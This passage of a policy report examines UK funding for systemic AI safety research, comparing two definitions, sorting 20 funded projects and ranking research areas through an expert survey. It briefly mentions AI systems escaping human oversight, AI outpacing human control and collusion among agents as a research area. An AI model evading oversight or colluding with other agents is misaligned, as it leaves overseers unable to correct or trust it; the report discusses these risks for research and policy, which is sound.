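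The two subjects overlap. In one alignment project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying incentives, including how to design institutions and rules around AI systems in use. That is close to the 2024 idea of systemic safety. Most of the institute's other examples, such as a Stanford project to make the results of training easier to predict, concern the model itself.

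The Alignment Project's second round has also stalled. In February 2026 the institute said applications would open that summer, but by August it had closed the scheme and thought a similar programme unlikely before the end of the year. The lack of a second phase of the Systemic AI Safety Grants may therefore reflect wider changes in how the institute funds research, not only a loss of interest in systemic safety.

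### Resilience in 2026

In June 2026 AISI still listed Societal Resilience among its research areas, asking how to make society more resilient as critical sectors adopt AI. Its budget was then £66 million a year, about 6% of which would have covered the whole first phase of systemic safety grants.

The month before, the institute had agreed to work with Microsoft. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes research on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience. The resilience work examines how chatbots interact with users "in sensitive contexts". This fits the priority on emotional dependence, but conversations between one person and a chatbot are only a small part of what the 2024 call meant by resilience, which also included how hospitals and power grids would cope. Microsoft could help by sharing information about how people use its products,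 though it also has an interest in findings that make those products look safe.

Meanwhile, ministers began to describe a wider set of plans in terms of resilience. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called in October for a "whole-society approach to resilience". Most of the measures concern cyberattacks and AI agents. In two pilots, the government had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in its own computer systems, and it planned to extend the work. The 2024 call had suggested a similar use of AI for defence.

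The government would also consider stronger legal protection for hospitals, utilities and other essential services, including against AI systems that escape human oversight. It planned to look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Macrae's grant was for research on learning from such incidents, though no link between the grant and the plan has been confirmed. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

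*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) compares the task to the creation of the factory inspectorate in 1833. Earlier laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The first four inspectors were responsible for thousands of mills. The comparison supports Narayan's case for expert institutions, but it also shows a limit of the institute, which has no enforcement powers.

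The institute's most prominent warning of the year was about control over AI. On 29 November its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. Burnham read two passages from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The Straits Times also reported, in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

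Burnham responded with four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. They apply mainly to the companies that build models. None covers how a bank or hospital should prepare for a model that fails, although the October plans partly address this.

Bernardi and colleagues' argument for adaptation is stronger if safety methods for models are as limited as the directors believe, at least for harms that a society can survive and repair. As a current example, Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, and that there was evidence AI had helped in an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. A department can prepare for such attacks with secure systems and a tested way of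 paying benefits when its computers are down. Neither would help much against the loss of control that the directors feared. Hendrycks and Mazeika had warned that people's ability to cope with that might be zero.

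## The two definitions tested against the funded projects

The 2024 call was about helping society cope with AI, while the 2021 roadmap was mainly about keeping AI systems from going wrong. The table compares the two definitions.

| | 2021 roadmap | 2024 call |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected | ML systems, and through them the people they could harm | Societies and their key infrastructure |
| Source of danger | Hazards around ML systems, such as insecure computers and bad decisions | AI in use, including accidents and misuse |
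| Remedy | New ML tools | Any useful method, including regulation, education and technical tools |
| Time horizon | Research to start within a few years, with an emphasis on long-term risks | Risks expected within two to five years |
| Who does the work | Technical ML researchers | Researchers in any field, with businesses, public bodies and charities |
| How success is judged | No overall measure, but tests for some tools, such as how early a warning of an attack comes | Promising directions for larger grants, and a shared understanding of the field |

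The main difference is in the first two rows, which are almost reversed. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The roadmap is about cases where a sound system fails because of its surroundings, such as when an intruder breaks into the hospital's network and alters the records the system reads. The call is about protecting the hospital, for example if the system goes offline on a busy night and the nurses are out of practice at setting priorities themselves.

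The two texts also approach the 2010 "Flash Crash" differently. In that crash, automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and set off a feedback loop that wiped out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues use it to argue for models that stay reliable in rare events, and put it under robustness rather than systemic safety. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* focuses on the market, suggesting simulations of financial failures and real-time market monitoring, and elsewhere asks what "circuit-breaking" algorithms could look like.

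The reversal is only partial. Hendrycks and colleagues also worried about automated attacks on power grids, which would hurt people who had nothing to do with ML. The call invited proposals for AI tools that detect and respond to cyberattacks by using what defenders know and attackers don't. A team building an AI intrusion detector could have cited either text in support. Yet neither the 20 project titles nor the institute's summary of the projects mentions such a tool, so the clearest overlap between the two texts seems to have led to no grant.

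### Four projects and two questions

The funded projects are a better test of the definitions than the wording is. One way to compare them is by whether they act on the model, on its setting or on both. Here, a project acts on the model if it tests or changes what an AI system does, and on the setting if it tests or changes the people, rules, organisations or other software around the system.

The other question is whether the project would count as systemic safety under the roadmap's definition. To count, it must address a hazard around ML systems that could make them fail or be misdirected, and its remedy must use ML.

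The answers below are this report's interpretation of public descriptions of the projects. Neither the institute nor the project teams classified the work this way, and for several projects little more than a title is public.

**Oxford's project on agents that operate computers** acts on the model. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* describes the project's aim as developing rigorous methods for evaluating and certifying the safety of agents in complex, dynamic environments. The environment matters because an attack may come from a web page, but the team is testing the agent. In the roadmap, this would be robustness research.

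**Macrae's project on learning from incidents** acts on the setting because it develops procedures for investigators. It arguably meets the roadmap's first condition, since an organisation that does not learn from failures may keep running a faulty system. It does not meet the second because an investigation is not an ML tool.

**C3Infer**, the Imperial project on confidential computing, also acts on the setting. Its firmware controls which programs may exchange data with the model, without changing the model itself. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the hazard it addresses when they write that private ML systems need secure computers to run on. But the firmware enforces its rules without using ML, so C3Infer fails the second condition too. This exclusion is odd, because the definition gives cybersecurity such a prominent place.

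**Oxford's project on information veracity** acts on both an AI assistant and the people who read its answers. The team uses ML to predict which websites are credible. These scores should improve the assistant's answers when it searches the web, and the assistant should then protect readers from false claims. Unreliable websites are a hazard in the assistant's surroundings, so using ML to identify them fits the roadmap's definition, although the project serves ordinary readers rather than leaders.

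### All 20 projects

Three projects on groups of agents are borderline under the roadmap's definition. Each agent is part of the others' surroundings, but Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned cooperation only as a possible future addition.

| Project | Acts on | Fits the roadmap? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, agents that operate computers | Model | No | Closer to robustness |
| Oxford, AI and Hard Choices | Model | No | Closer to alignment |
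| Turing Institute, disinformation after attacks | Setting | No | Protects public order, mainly through policy |
| Queen Mary, WAIS | Setting | No | Develops workers' skills |
| King's, skills for cyber-physical systems | Setting | No | Develops operators' skills |
| Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin, public sector | Setting | No | Guides public bodies |
| Health and Safety Executive, SAFEHAZ | Setting | No | Studies the use of AI at hazardous sites |
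| Nottingham, learning from incidents | Setting | No | Remedy is investigation |
| Glasgow and Edinburgh, WearAI | Setting | No | Protects people from wearable AI |
| Ulster, AI agents in the courts | Setting | No | Remedy is guidelines and policy |
| Imperial, C3Infer | Setting | No | Right hazard, but the remedy is firmware |
| Oxford, information veracity | Both | Yes | Uses ML against unreliable sources |
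| King's, cooperation among agents | Both | Borderline | Depends on whether cooperation counts |
| Edinburgh, agents in games | Both | Borderline | Depends on whether cooperation counts |
| Leeds, agents in telecoms | Both | Borderline | Depends on whether cooperation counts |
| Newton's Tree, CLIO | Both | No | Closer to monitoring |
| Coventry, synthetic driving data | Both | No | Closer to robustness |
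| Southampton, PRIV-LOC | Both | No | Protects people from a capable model |
| Edinburgh, AEGIS | Unclear | Unclear | Little public beyond the title |
| East Anglia and Sussex, BRA(AI)N | Unclear | Unclear | Little public beyond the title |

Two projects act on the model, nine act on the setting, seven act on both, and two are unclear. Only one project clearly fits the roadmap's definition. Three are borderline, 14 don't fit, and two are unclear.

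Someone who regards a group of agents as a larger AI system would move three projects from "both" to "model". That would weaken the case for counting those three under the roadmap, but it would not affect the nine "setting" projects.

### Is systemic safety separate from model safety?

*Examples of systemic AI safety projects* distinguishes systemic AI safety from work on the models themselves. Half of the 18 projects that can be sorted act at least partly on a model. The distinction therefore helps describe where most of the effort goes, but it does not divide research into two separate kinds.

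The institute's other texts separate the two kinds of work less strictly. In its FAQ, the AI Safety Institute called them "interconnected fronts". The programme objectives that the AI Security Institute listed after choosing the winners include methods to ensure that AI systems "operate safely and predictably at scale", which could also be the objective of a team working purely on model safety.

Some of the overlap is unavoidable. Coventry's project begins with flaws in training data and ends with traffic on a road network. A researcher who studied only the data or only the traffic would miss how the harm spreads. In the Leeds project, a change to one agent also changes the conditions in which the others work.

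This does not explain the two projects that act only on the model. The institute may have thought that certificates for agents would help a bank decide which agents to allow on its computers. That argument is reasonable, but it would also justify most ordinary tests of models, since somebody can use the results to decide what to buy.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoided the difficulty by describing their four problems as interdependent. An anomaly detector, for example, belongs to monitoring but can also reveal a cyberattack. They compared safety research to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, where the next slice may stop a danger that slips through the one before.

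### Did the government take over an academic field?

Only one of the 20 funded projects clearly belonged to the roadmap's programme. A funder that wanted to carry out that programme would hardly have chosen these projects. So although the roadmap used the term first, the British government probably did not take over an existing academic field and pay for more of it.

The official texts also present systemic AI safety as new. In May 2024 the UK government wanted to "kickstart" a research programme and invited researchers from any field. In October the AI Safety Institute called systemic AI safety "an emerging area of research", and no footnote in its post cited the roadmap.

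Still, counting only one project out of 20 understates how much the two definitions have in common. If the remedy did not have to use ML, seven projects would fit, or ten with the borderline ones. The additions would include C3Infer and the five projects on workplaces, public bodies and hazardous industries. Those five would qualify because operators who have lost their skills, or managers who ignore reports of faults, can make an AI system fail just as a hacker can. Much of the disagreement is therefore about methods. The main difference in subject is harm from AI that works well, such as a model that correctly identifies where a stranger took a photograph.

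The names may be similar because both texts draw on safety engineering, and the two groups could have arrived at "systemic safety" independently. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a defence report called "System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition". They expected that organisations like those running nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers might one day operate ML systems.

### Arguments for and against each definition

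The call's definition covers harm that occurs without any AI system failing. In the earlier bond fund example, every saver gets sensible advice and the pension scheme still loses money. Hospitals and banks can also act on this kind of research without a developer's permission. For example, a hospital can prepare for an outage without knowing how the model works.

The main objection is that the definition is too broad, since even a team that tests models can present its work as protecting their users. The institute could answer by asking applicants to name the service they want to protect and say what its staff would do differently if the research succeeded. Macrae could name hospitals and their investigators. The Oxford agents team could name an employer deciding whether to let agents use its computers, which would give the team a reason to study that decision too. The requirement would be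 harder to meet for early research such as Yali Du's work on cooperation, which does not yet have a particular service to protect.

An advantage of the roadmap's definition is that a researcher can quickly check an idea against it. It also aims at finished tools, which matter when competition tempts companies to neglect safety. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 737 MAX, which Boeing built with unsafe design choices to keep up with a rival. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that regulators can set higher and more practical standards if researchers have already produced solutions companies can use. For instance, a regulator can require a power company to install an intrusion detector only if a good one exists.

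The definition's weakness is that it calls for protecting AI systems even where people would be safer relying on them less. In the hospital example, a researcher following the roadmap might secure the network and keep the software running, but the definition gives them no reason to make sure the nurses could manage without the software.

For a public funder, the call's definition is the better starting point, provided the funder adds a way to choose between risks. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they were writing for ML specialists and left policy to others. That is a good defence of a research agenda, but it would not be enough for a government, which is responsible for the patients whether or not the solution involves ML.

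### Societal resilience in the Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the two ideas different names and puts them in different places. It came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It covers technical research on general-purpose AI, which it divides into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment.

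"Societal resilience research" is one of three areas in the document's control category. The document recommends strengthening economic, biological and information security infrastructure against disruption and misuse. It also recommends studying how institutions and norms can adapt to AI systems that act autonomously, and how organisations can coordinate their response to an incident. These recommendations are close to the British call, and the document cites Bernardi and colleagues in support.

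The document's section on risk assessment includes "system safety assessment", an idea closer to the roadmap's, and cites a textbook chapter by Hendrycks called "Systemic safety". Its example is a company that notices worrying behaviour in its AI system. The danger then depends partly on whether staff can alert senior management and get the problem dealt with.

Hendrycks and Steinhardt contributed to the document, as did three people from the British institute and Reihaneh Rabbany, a co-leader of the information veracity project. The two groups were therefore in contact by then.

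*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts resilience under the heading of control, which it defines as monitoring an AI system and intervening so that it behaves as desired. The heading is awkward because a hospital with a good plan for outages isn't controlling any AI system. Resilience also gets only one paragraph, while the monitoring of AI systems gets several pages, so the document gives little guidance on where to start. Its new overview of priorities by policy area could make the document easier for officials to use.

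### What the expert survey can and cannot tell a funder

The Singapore document does not rank its priorities. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) tried to rank 105 areas of technical research. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025, each rating only the areas they knew.

Respondents gave two scores from 1 to 5. Importance meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average scores:

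promise = importance × tractability

The table shows the closest match for six of the British projects. The matches are again a matter of judgement. The ranks are out of 76 because 29 areas received too few ratings to be ranked.

| Area in the survey | Closest project | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring and evaluating groups of agents | King's, cooperation | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
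| Managing conflicts between values | Oxford, AI and Hard Choices | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 | 10 |
| Safety when agents interact | Leeds, telecoms | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 | 11 |
| Detecting and preventing collusion | Edinburgh, games | 4.43 | 3.80 | 16.83 | 17 |
| Evaluating the tools given to agents | Oxford, agents that operate computers | 4.11 | 3.89 | 15.99 | 20 |
| Confidential computing | Imperial, C3Infer | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.67 | 23 |

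All six areas rank in the top third, which suggests that the institute chose worthwhile technical subjects, including those of the two projects that seem closest to model safety. But only four to nine people rated each area, so the exact order means little. Respondents may also have favoured their own specialities.

An area can score well for tractability and still need more than a small grant. Respondents were judging what roughly $10 million could achieve in a single area, which is twice the maximum cost of all 20 projects in the first phase of the British programme (£4 million, or roughly $5 million). For confidential computing, O'Brien and colleagues recommended programmes of two to five years costing more than $10 million. The Imperial team built a working prototype with far less, but a prototype is a long way from a system that hospitals or law firms could buy.

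The survey can't show whether the institute was right to fund training for workers or investigations of incidents. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and sociotechnical research, so most of the projects that act only on the setting match the survey's research areas loosely at best, as with the area on collaboration between people and AI. Their absence from the survey isn't evidence against them, as a low rank would have been.

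The threshold for severe harm would not necessarily rule them out. Faulty software that missed tumours in many hospitals could kill more than 100 people, even if no single hospital had a disaster.

O'Brien and colleagues hoped that later surveys would cover the research they had left out. Those surveys would need different respondents, such as hospital managers, grid engineers and union safety representatives, who would know more about whether $10 million could make their workplaces safer. Of the 43 people who described their background in the original survey, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy.
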